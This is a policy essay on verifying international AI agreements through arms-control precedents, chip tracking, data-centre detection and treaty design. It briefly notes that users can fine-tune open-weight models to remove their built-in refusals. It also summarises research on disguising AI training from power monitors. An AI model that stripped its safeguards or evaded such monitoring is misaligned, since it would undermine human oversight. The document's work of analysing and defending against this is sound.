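The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had to deal with a banned weapon that could be disguised as a permitted one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the SS-20, which the treaty banned, into bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty did not limit. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators feared that some canisters might contain SS-20s.

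The two missiles differed in one way that inspectors could measure from outside. The SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two governments turned this into a procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at two Soviet bases. Its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
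2. At later inspections, the team measured each canister from outside while the hosts watched and recorded the same data.
3. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Each visit lasted at most 24 hours and involved no more than ten inspectors. In the treaty's first three years, each country carried out all 60 short-notice inspections it was allowed, though not every inspection involved radiation equipment.

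In this case, experts could measure a physical signal and compare it with an objective standard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with AI verification, where no similar measurement can show in advance that a system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its decisions, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

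A hash is the closest thing to the neutron benchmark, and in one respect it is much more precise. But a hash shows only whether two files are identical, so it can't distinguish a minor bug fix from a forbidden targeting model. The neutron reading was related to what the treaty banned, and it could tolerate a 50 per cent error because one warhead is so different from three.

The missiles were also hard to replace. The Soviet Union would have needed spare SS-20s to cheat at a converted base, and it was destroying its declared stock under the treaty. By the end of May 1991, both countries had eliminated all their declared missiles. A forbidden AI model, by contrast, could fit on a memory card, and a soldier could install it after the inspectors had gone.

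Parts of the procedure could still work for AI. Two governments could jointly record a drone's approved software, let the hosts watch the instruments, and choose a few drones at random for a full examination. They would then know what software those drones were running that day.

### When the weights are public

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, filter answers, limit the number of requests and switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can do none of these things and receives no records. Users can also train the model further to remove its built-in refusals. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so controls on large clusters don't help much either.

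Once a developer has released a model's weights, its remaining control over their use is mostly the licence, which is hard to enforce against an army. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had built ChatBIT, a military system for command and intelligence work, on an early version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT among the systems that had reached the demonstration stage. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In 2023 someone leaked the first Llama model on the message board 4chan, after Meta had tried to restrict it to approved researchers.

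Some outside controls still work after a model's weights are published. A cloud company can refuse to host the model, and a government can restrict sales of the chips that run it. Open weights also make it easier to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run, because anyone can run the same prompts on the published weights and compare the answers. But this check only helps with providers that take part.

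The gap between closed and open models determines how long a developer's controls can delay the spread of an ability. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This estimate is a year old and based on general test scores, so the gap may be wider for a particular military skill. If three months is roughly right, governments that rely on access controls have very little time to prepare for open models with the same abilities.

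Lamberth and Scharre suggest that export controls on chips may need matching controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Such controls would have to apply before a model is published, so the decision to publish is probably the last point when a rule can affect everyone who might use it.

### Development and deployment compared

| | Monitoring development | Monitoring deployment |
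|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large training runs need big clusters; research and small runs are hard to see | Weapons and data centres are visible, but their software is not |
| Number of sites | Few for the largest runs | Many, including bases, vehicles and private computers |
| Secrets exposed | Training methods, data and unreleased abilities | Users' requests, military plans and weaknesses in weapons |
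| Time left to act | Often weeks or months | Often very little, though an operator can switch off a hosted model |
| Knowledge of actual use | Little, since the uses may not exist yet | Much more, if the records are complete and honest |

Monitoring development requires checking fewer sites and leaves more time to act than monitoring deployment, at least while powerful models need large training runs. Neither stage is clearly better for protecting secrets. A company might rather reveal its customers' monthly totals than its training methods, while an army might rather reveal how it trained its targeting software than how it uses it.

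There is a strong case for checking AI systems after deployment because most harm depends on how people use them. The same image model can find earthquake survivors or find soldiers to shoot. The law of war also focuses on use. Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, whatever software they use. Checks on training can only suggest what might happen later, so examining that decision and the people responsible for it requires checks on deployment.

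Controlling AI at deployment also leaves researchers free to do their work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure about the military importance of AI may overreact, for instance by restricting publications or researchers' travel. They note that civilian and military AI are unusually close, so broad restrictions on development would affect a lot of harmless work. The industrial-age treaties avoided this problem by limiting weapons and their use rather than chemistry or engines.

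Rules on how weapons are used can sometimes work without inspectors, because the victims notice a violation and can retaliate. But Lamberth and Scharre find that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances have generally held up worse in war than complete bans, and that accidents can cause these partial rules to collapse. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A targeting model that mistook a hospital for a barracks could have the same effect. Its victims might also be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had chosen the target, and therefore whether anyone had broken a rule on autonomy.

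The case for waiting until deployment to check an AI system is strongest when harmful use requires a visible weapon, a chain of command and people who can be held accountable. It is much weaker for a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon. If the developer has published the model's weights, inspectors may have no operator to visit, and there could be no evidence of misuse until an outbreak occurs.

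## Undeclared activity and mixed civilian and military use

Chip counts, sealed records and weapons inspections all start from a list of sites to visit. A state could break an agreement by doing forbidden work at an unlisted site, using a listed data centre for unreported work, or moving chips and models out of a listed data centre. Nuclear inspectors have faced all three kinds of problem. AI adds another because companies and armed forces openly use the same models.

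| Case | Nuclear counterpart | AI example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | A secret enrichment plant | A data centre missing from a state's declaration | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use, informants |
| Declared site, undeclared purpose | Secret plutonium work at an inspected research centre | A large training run in a data centre declared for serving customers | Unexplained chip time |
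| Diversion | Taking enriched uranium out of an inspected store | Moving registered chips, or copying a model, to a military site | Missing chips; for a copied model, often nothing |
| Open hybrid use | No close counterpart | One commercial model that serves banks and a targeting staff | Contracts and usage records |

An inventory check can reveal that uranium has been diverted from a store or chips from a data centre, because less remains than the records show, but it won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there.

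### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had a hidden nuclear site, did secret work at a declared one and planned to divert nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order.

After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers learned that Iraq had been building enrichment plants at undeclared sites, including Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. At the declared site of Tuwaitha, scientists had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium, partly from fuel irradiated in an inspected reactor. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb, but the war interrupted it.

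The inspectors had roughly followed the rules, which required them to measure declared material at agreed points in declared buildings. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no practice of using this power to look for secret plants. In 1993 it requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

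### Looking for what a state has not declared

The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. It is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

Under the protocol, a state must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of certain equipment, every building on a nuclear site and plans for the next ten years. It must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. For example, it would have to declare a government laboratory that tests centrifuge rotors without uranium. This is one of the few arms control rules on research and development backed by inspections. The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", much as export controls do.

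Inspectors can also visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. The host can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. The protocol forbids them to check every declaration mechanically, so they must choose where a visit would be useful.

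Environmental samples help nuclear inspectors work out what happened in a building before they arrived. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium and measures how enriched they are. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran before allowing inspectors to take samples. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. An AI training run leaves no such particles, and the nearest equivalents are electricity bills, purchase records and the memories of staff.

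The IAEA then compares its sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news, scientific papers and information from other governments. If a company imports specialised pumps that match no declared plant, for example, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. The agency's database of public material gathers new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it.

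Krawec examined whether 24 of the agency's tools could be used with AI. A public database of press reports is among the easiest to copy, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compulsory inventory of data centre hardware would be much harder to copy, since no international body has the power to demand one, but inspectors would learn more about hidden chips from it than from press reports.

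The new methods did not end secret nuclear programmes. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and IAEA samples from the site later showed traces of uranium. All three leads came from outside the IAEA, whose inspectors then helped establish what each site was.

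Baker points out that the public would not know about a nuclear programme that was kept secret well enough. He thinks there have probably been few such programmes, partly because states usually want nuclear weapons to deter others and so have a reason to announce them. Of the ten states generally thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a state that secretly trained a model for hacking or intelligence analysis could benefit from it for years without telling anyone.

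The IAEA aims to detect about 90 per cent of significant diversions, but this target is for measuring known stocks and is weak evidence of how often inspectors would find an unknown plant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) nevertheless infers from it that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. Similarly, random checks of AI training records can't find a data centre whose records are not in the sample.

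### Inspections on demand

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site even if no declaration lists it. The accused state can't refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The accused state has some control over access. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and it can negotiate which rooms they enter and what it may cover up. It must let them into the area they asked to see within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

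Several risks may explain why no member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and would look foolish if the team found nothing. The accused could demand an inspection in return. Members have preferred to ask questions through diplomatic channels, and in Syria the convention's organisation sent special fact-finding missions instead. The right may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. After decades without a request, the first one would be a more serious accusation than the drafters probably intended.

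An AI agreement could borrow the procedure, with two changes. First, it would need a routine version, such as a yearly quota of short-notice visits like the one in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so that a request would not be taken as an insult. Second, the time limits would have to be shorter, because after 108 hours inspectors would still find a large data centre's chips, cooling and power supply but could not count on finding complete logs.

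### Ten ways to find a data centre or a training run

Someone has to suspect a particular place before anyone can demand a visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect an unauthorised data centre or training run, sorted by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Cooperation needed | Method | What it could reveal | Precedent |
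|---|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellites and other remote sensing | Cooling equipment, heat, construction | IAEA use of satellite images |
| None from the suspected state | Whistleblowers | Sites and projects known to insiders | US rewards for reporting securities fraud |
| None from the suspected state | Energy monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Economists' checks on Chinese growth figures |
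| None from the suspected state | Customs data | Imports beyond what declared sites need | US checks on the end use of arms exports |
| None from the suspected state | Financial intelligence | Unusual payments for hardware | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
| Access to sites | Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips; activity logs | New START inspections |
| Access to sites | Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips produced | Inspections of chemical plants |
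| Access to sites | AI developer inspections | Code, training records, staff accounts | IAEA inspections |
| Rules on chip design | Location tracking | Where each chip is | Tracking of nuclear material and medicines |
| Rules on chip design | Reporting by the chip | Forbidden uses or connections | Nvidia chips that detected cryptocurrency mining |

A government could start using the first five methods immediately. They can give it reason to suspect a hidden site, but are much less likely to establish what the computers there are doing. The other five can provide better evidence, though mostly about sites and chips already covered by the agreement.

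The American fraud programme pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing how Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An AI programme could offer rewards on that scale, but it could not fund them from fines, because a government that hides a data centre will not pay one. Nvidia's mining limit is a more doubtful precedent, because the company once accidentally released software that disabled it.

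Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a good measurement of a site's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of its computing. As at declared sites, electricity use can set a rough upper limit on the number of chips but can't give an exact count.

The pattern of electricity use may reveal more than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether software can recognise training from power readings even when the operator tries to disguise it, a question earlier research had largely left open. The software classifies readings in five-minute windows and wrongly flags about 1 per cent of the windows without training. Most forms of concealment did not defeat it, and the few that made detection harder also slowed the training or made the model learn less efficiently.

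Even in the hardest cases, the software flagged training at several times the false alarm rate, so evidence builds up over a long training run. Suppose it flags 3 per cent of the windows during hidden training and 1 per cent otherwise, and that each window is independent of the others. After one day, an analyst would expect about nine flags with training and three without, a difference that could be chance. After a week, the analyst would expect about 60 and 20, which would be very hard to explain as chance. The method requires detailed readings from the building, so it suits a declared or suspected site better than a search of a whole country.

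Satellite images can cover a whole country, but people still have to interpret them. Epoch AI maps large data centres using images, permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's judgement that about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operating at one site. Epoch based this on turbines that looked connected, how little construction there was around them, and earlier posts by Elon Musk.

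Relying on a company's own statements is risky. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of two sites, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Activity at the sites did not always match the companies' accounts. These companies wanted attention, so a government that wanted to avoid it would presumably leave much less public information.

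### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend searching for chips more than for buildings. In their view, a state could fairly easily hide a site with 5,000 chips, which uses roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and several such sites could share one training run. They think looking for buildings might work if an agreement only had to cover sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

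Searching for buildings would also pick up a lot of harmless activity. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity. Some of the other data centres run secret government networks, and no state would want to let foreigners inspect them just to show that they contain no AI chips. Chips are closer to what the agreement covers, and fewer than 20 factories made the advanced ones.

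The harder part is finding the millions of chips that those factories have already sold, because investigators would have to reconstruct where they went. Epoch AI's figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, show how far public information gets them:

- Epoch counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them.
- Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.
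- It had located the data centres that housed only about 15 per cent of all the chips, although it had looked only for very large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

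Chips can leave the known supply chain through smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings that stated their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though this evidence is patchy. CNAS estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many buyers, but 140,000 H100s gathered in one place and run at the rate assumed for declared runs could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

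*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that states declare their chip sites in stages. For example, they could declare every site with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, within 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller sites later. This would give intelligence services time to improve their search before it had to cover small clusters. The draft would not register every loose chip, on the assumption that few would remain outside the declared sites and that informants would help to find new clusters.

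### How much could stay hidden

The size of a hidden site affects how visible it is and what it can do. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size, and how long a site of that size would take to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

| H100s or equivalent | Electricity | What is visible outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site with heavy power and cooling equipment | 29 days |
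| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | About 290 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | About 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | About 80 years |

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data centre. A building for 10,000 chips may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger one. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller sites.

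Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to conceivably check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary buildings have similar demand. Even at 10 megawatts, investigators would have to distinguish data centres from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

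These figures describe sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but they don't publish their success rates.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they cooperated on an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the same proposal, report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that states could declare. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and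 says that its members had different intuitions.

The remaining 1.5 per cent of the chips that Epoch attributed to China would be about 17,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six months. CNAS's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 alone is eight times as large. Both figures can be right only if investigators could find most of the smuggled chips or the Chinese government declared them, so 98.5 per cent looks optimistic for China.

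The AI Futures Project argues that a secret project with so few chips would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the declared projects would stay far ahead. That argument is reasonable if the agreement is meant to manage competition, but less reassuring if the aim is to keep a particular ability from existing at all. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do in about a month what used to take it 290 days.

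A limit on research would be even harder to enforce, since a small team may need few chips to test a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared organisations. It ranks its 28 mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of cost and benefit.

### One model for companies and armies

A military can use a commercial model openly. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The same month, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use so that American agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In December, OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril agreed to work together on defences against drones. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

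The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese government has spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting private companies whose AI has practical defence uses. Some of these companies analyse satellite images, flight trackers and shipping data. Businesses buy this analysis to follow markets, but it can also show where American forces are moving, and an army can use it without converting the civilian product.

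If a model does need converting, this can be quick. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and declares, truthfully, that it is for business customers. A defence ministry then trains a copy further on its own data, using 1 per cent as much computing. On 5,000 chips of the older type, this takes about six days. Training the whole model on those chips would have taken about 19 months. Within a week, the company's declaration no longer describes what the model is for.

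Many developers may not notice that their civilian products could be put to military or harmful use. For *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) consulted smaller AI companies, which commonly said that such uses were rarely a top priority. Diplomacy has a similar gap, because the talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI concentrate on systems made for armed forces, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out how others could turn civilian AI into a weapon.

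### Judging by purpose

Ordinary chemicals posed the same difficulty for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. Under the convention's general-purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An ink maker can therefore keep thiodiglycol, but it would have to explain a stock far larger than its factory could use.

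A criterion based on purpose doesn't go out of date as a list does. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one of them in the English city of Salisbury, but the convention had always banned making them as weapons.

The criterion works because inspectors don't have to rely on intention alone and can compare a claimed purpose with the kind and amount of chemical they find. For AI, the kind of model helps if the model is narrow. A system trained only to recognise armoured vehicles from the air is hard to present as a farming tool, but a general-purpose model is consistent with almost any claimed purpose. The number of copies is not useful evidence, because a company and an army may each need only one. The amount of computing is slightly better evidence, since a hospital would struggle to justify running 100,000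 chips for an appointment service.

In practice, chemical inspectors spend most of their time on listed chemicals, and leave the wider criterion largely to national laws and to cases where someone already suspects a violation. An AI agreement could divide the work the same way, with routine inspections for large training runs and clusters, and a general ban on certain purposes for everything else. The ban would rarely help states find evidence of a violation, but it would give them a legal basis for a complaint if evidence emerged.

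### Conditions on use

A seller can also limit what the buyer does with a product, as governments have long done with arms exports. Wasil and colleagues explain that under the American Blue Lantern programme, officials check a buyer before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. An official can visit a warehouse to see whether an exported radar is still there, but a developer can't check on a model this way once the customer has its own copy or uses a classified network. The developer then has to rely mainly on the customer's promise to follow the conditions.

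Developers also change their policies on military use. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Neither change broke an international agreement, so a rival government that had relied on the old policies would have had no right to object.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons shows what can happen when a developer restricts how its own government uses its AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for those two uses. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply chain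 risk, a label the United States had previously used only for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged this in court, with mixed results in the first months.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said its contract and technical safeguards also excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The two companies stated similar limits. They differed mainly over who would decide whether a use was acceptable and what wording that decision would rest on.

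The Pentagon maintained that it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Its objection to Anthropic's terms does not prove that it intended those uses, but the case shows how little another country could rely on such terms. Although Anthropic kept to them at considerable cost, they limited only one supplier, and the department turned to other companies' models.

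End-use conditions would be more useful if the government accepted them in an agreement. The company could then report a breach of a public rule and not just of its own policy. However, its employees would still need to see how the military used the model, and they would need legal protection for telling a foreign inspector about it, which no government has offered.

### Separate military and civilian facilities

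States could instead keep military and civilian AI in different buildings and open only the civilian ones to inspectors. India did something similar with its nuclear programme, which had long combined electricity generation with weapons work. Under a plan it published in 2006 as part of a deal with the United States, it placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014. Inspectors could visit these reactors without learning much about the weapons programme. Critics objected that importing fuel for them would let India save more of its own uranium for bombs.

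Separating civilian from military AI would mainly reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. A data centre that served only companies would hold no military requests for an inspector to see. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but describes severe political barriers to detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons. Separation would let inspectors start with civilian data centres, where verification is most likely to succeed.

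The critics' objection to India's plan applies even more strongly to AI. A company could train a model in an inspected building, and the army could then copy it to a closed one. Separation therefore can't stop a military from using the best civilian models, but it could limit what the military trains itself if the agreement also capped the number of chips in closed sites. Inspectors could count chips entering through a single gate, much as they once measured missiles leaving a factory, without seeing what the chips computed. With a cap of 5,000 older chips, a state could adapt a large model in days but would need more than a year to train one from scratch.

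The United States and China would both have to change course to keep military AI in separate facilities from civilian AI. The Pentagon buys commercial models because they are better and cheaper than anything it could build alone, and it rents much of its computing from companies that also serve civilian customers. China's policy is to bring its private AI companies and its armed forces closer together. With separate facilities, each country would have to pay for idle chips and duplicate staff, in return for inspections that cover only the civilian facilities.

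## International arrangements for groups of related risks

Counting the chips in a large data centre gives inspectors evidence about several dangers. A developer could use the same chips to train a model that breaks into computer networks, helps someone make a weapon, escapes human control or gives bad advice to a general in a crisis. A separate agreement on each danger would need its own list of data centres, people able to test models and a way to ask about suspicious sites. Governments could save effort by treating the dangers as a risk cluster, a group of risks that inspectors can monitor by checking the same objects.

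Sharing the work could also reduce opportunities for spying. If four agreements each provided for two visits a year to the same 40 data centres, inspectors would make 320 visits a year and might see something secret on any of them. A shared system would need 80. But the organisation running it would hold chip counts, test results and accident reports for the same sites, so one leak could do more damage.

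### What makes a cluster workable

Risks belong in the same international arrangement when the same evidence bears on all of them. All four risks come from AI, but that common cause is not enough to group them, because the evidence an inspector could see for each overlaps only partly.

| Risk | What chip counts and model tests can reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Large training runs; how well a commercial model can hack | Small or open-weight models; a state's secret hacking tools |
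| Help with making weapons | Large training runs; how much a general model helps | Small specialised models; laboratory work |
| Loss of control | Large training runs; whether agents ignore their limits | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Military escalation | What a commercial model can do before an army adapts it | Command procedures; how far officers trust the software |

Cyberattack, help with weapons and loss of control can be grouped fairly well, because the leading general models raise all three risks and evaluators already test for them. This grouping still misses some cases. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the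 software predicted to be far more toxic. A register of large data centres would almost certainly have missed this work.

Secrecy can also make it hard to cover a group of related risks with one arrangement. An army's shells are just as useful after an inspector counts them, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from being secret. Shared monitoring could therefore cover the hacking skills of commercial models, and accidents involving those models, but could hardly cover an intelligence agency's tools.

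Military escalation is the risk least suited to a shared arrangement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. Counting chips would not reveal this reliance. Different risks may also require different member countries. Rules on the largest training runs need the few countries with very big clusters, while rules on biological weapons need every country with a capable laboratory.

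Grouping also affects how closely states have to watch each other. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may need nearly a nine-in-ten chance of noticing a rival's secret programme if that programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. Suppose that a second agreement doubles the reward for restraint from 10 to 20, and that cheating on either one ends both. If the weapon is still worth 50 and the programme still costs 1, the condition on τ, the chance of noticing, becomes

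(0.2 + 0.8τ) × 20 ≥ 0.2 × 50 − 1

and a chance of about 31 per cent is enough.

Coe and Vaynman did not apply their model to linked agreements. The improvement disappears if the cheater wants to break both, because its gains and costs then also double and the required chance returns to about 88 per cent. The threat may also be hard to believe, since a government that gave up cooperation on biological weapons over a hacking dispute would hurt itself. It seems wiser to share the monitoring but let states suspend one part of the agreement without losing the rest.

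### A framework agreement with protocols

The ozone treaties are the usual model for an agreement that grows over time. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not commit to cutting any particular chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers.

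The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule of cuts for a chemical already on its list by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. The decision binds all of them within months. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the ozone layer and on possible substitutes. The original plan was to halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but the parties tightened it until rich countries had to stop producing them, with a few exceptions, by 1996.

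An AI agreement could divide changes the same way, so that parties could move a compute threshold by a quick decision but would have to ratify a new duty. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges with a similar structure. States would first agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, and then add protocols on particular problems.

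The ozone treaties had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. The first was that scientists could eventually detect undeclared production of banned gases in the atmosphere, where AI training leaves no similar trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The second advantage was that chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

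A framework convention can also gain few binding commitments. The 1992 climate convention began much like the ozone convention, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which added binding emissions cuts.

### Overlapping institutions

States may never agree on a single framework. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of institutions with no overall hierarchy. It included the UN climate talks, clubs of large economies, development banks and the ozone treaties, which also limited some greenhouse gases. They thought this could work better than one comprehensive treaty because governments could move at different speeds on different problems and change one institution without renegotiating all the others.

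They judged such a patchwork by whether its parts are compatible, its institutions are accountable, its rules are clear, and the whole is durable, well informed and fair. They did not claim that every patchwork works well.

International rules on AI already look like a regime complex, with separate talks on autonomous weapons, summits on military AI, the Council of Europe's convention, and European and American laws. These arrangements work poorly together. An incident during a test at an American company might concern several of these institutions, but none of them could combine the test results, the chip records and information on the model's military use. A common register of large data centres could connect the institutions without placing them under one authority.

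### Supplier clubs

The sellers of a technology can set rules without waiting for the buyers to agree. India's nuclear test of 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 members keep common lists of goods, ask buyers to accept inspections and tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member. But they decide by consensus, and each enforces the rules through its own laws. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors.

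AI chips suit a suppliers' club because few companies make the processors, the memory and the manufacturing equipment. Suppliers could require buyers to register large orders and report resales, and could agree on what a buyer must reveal about a data centre. These rules would help find undeclared data centres in countries that depend on imports.

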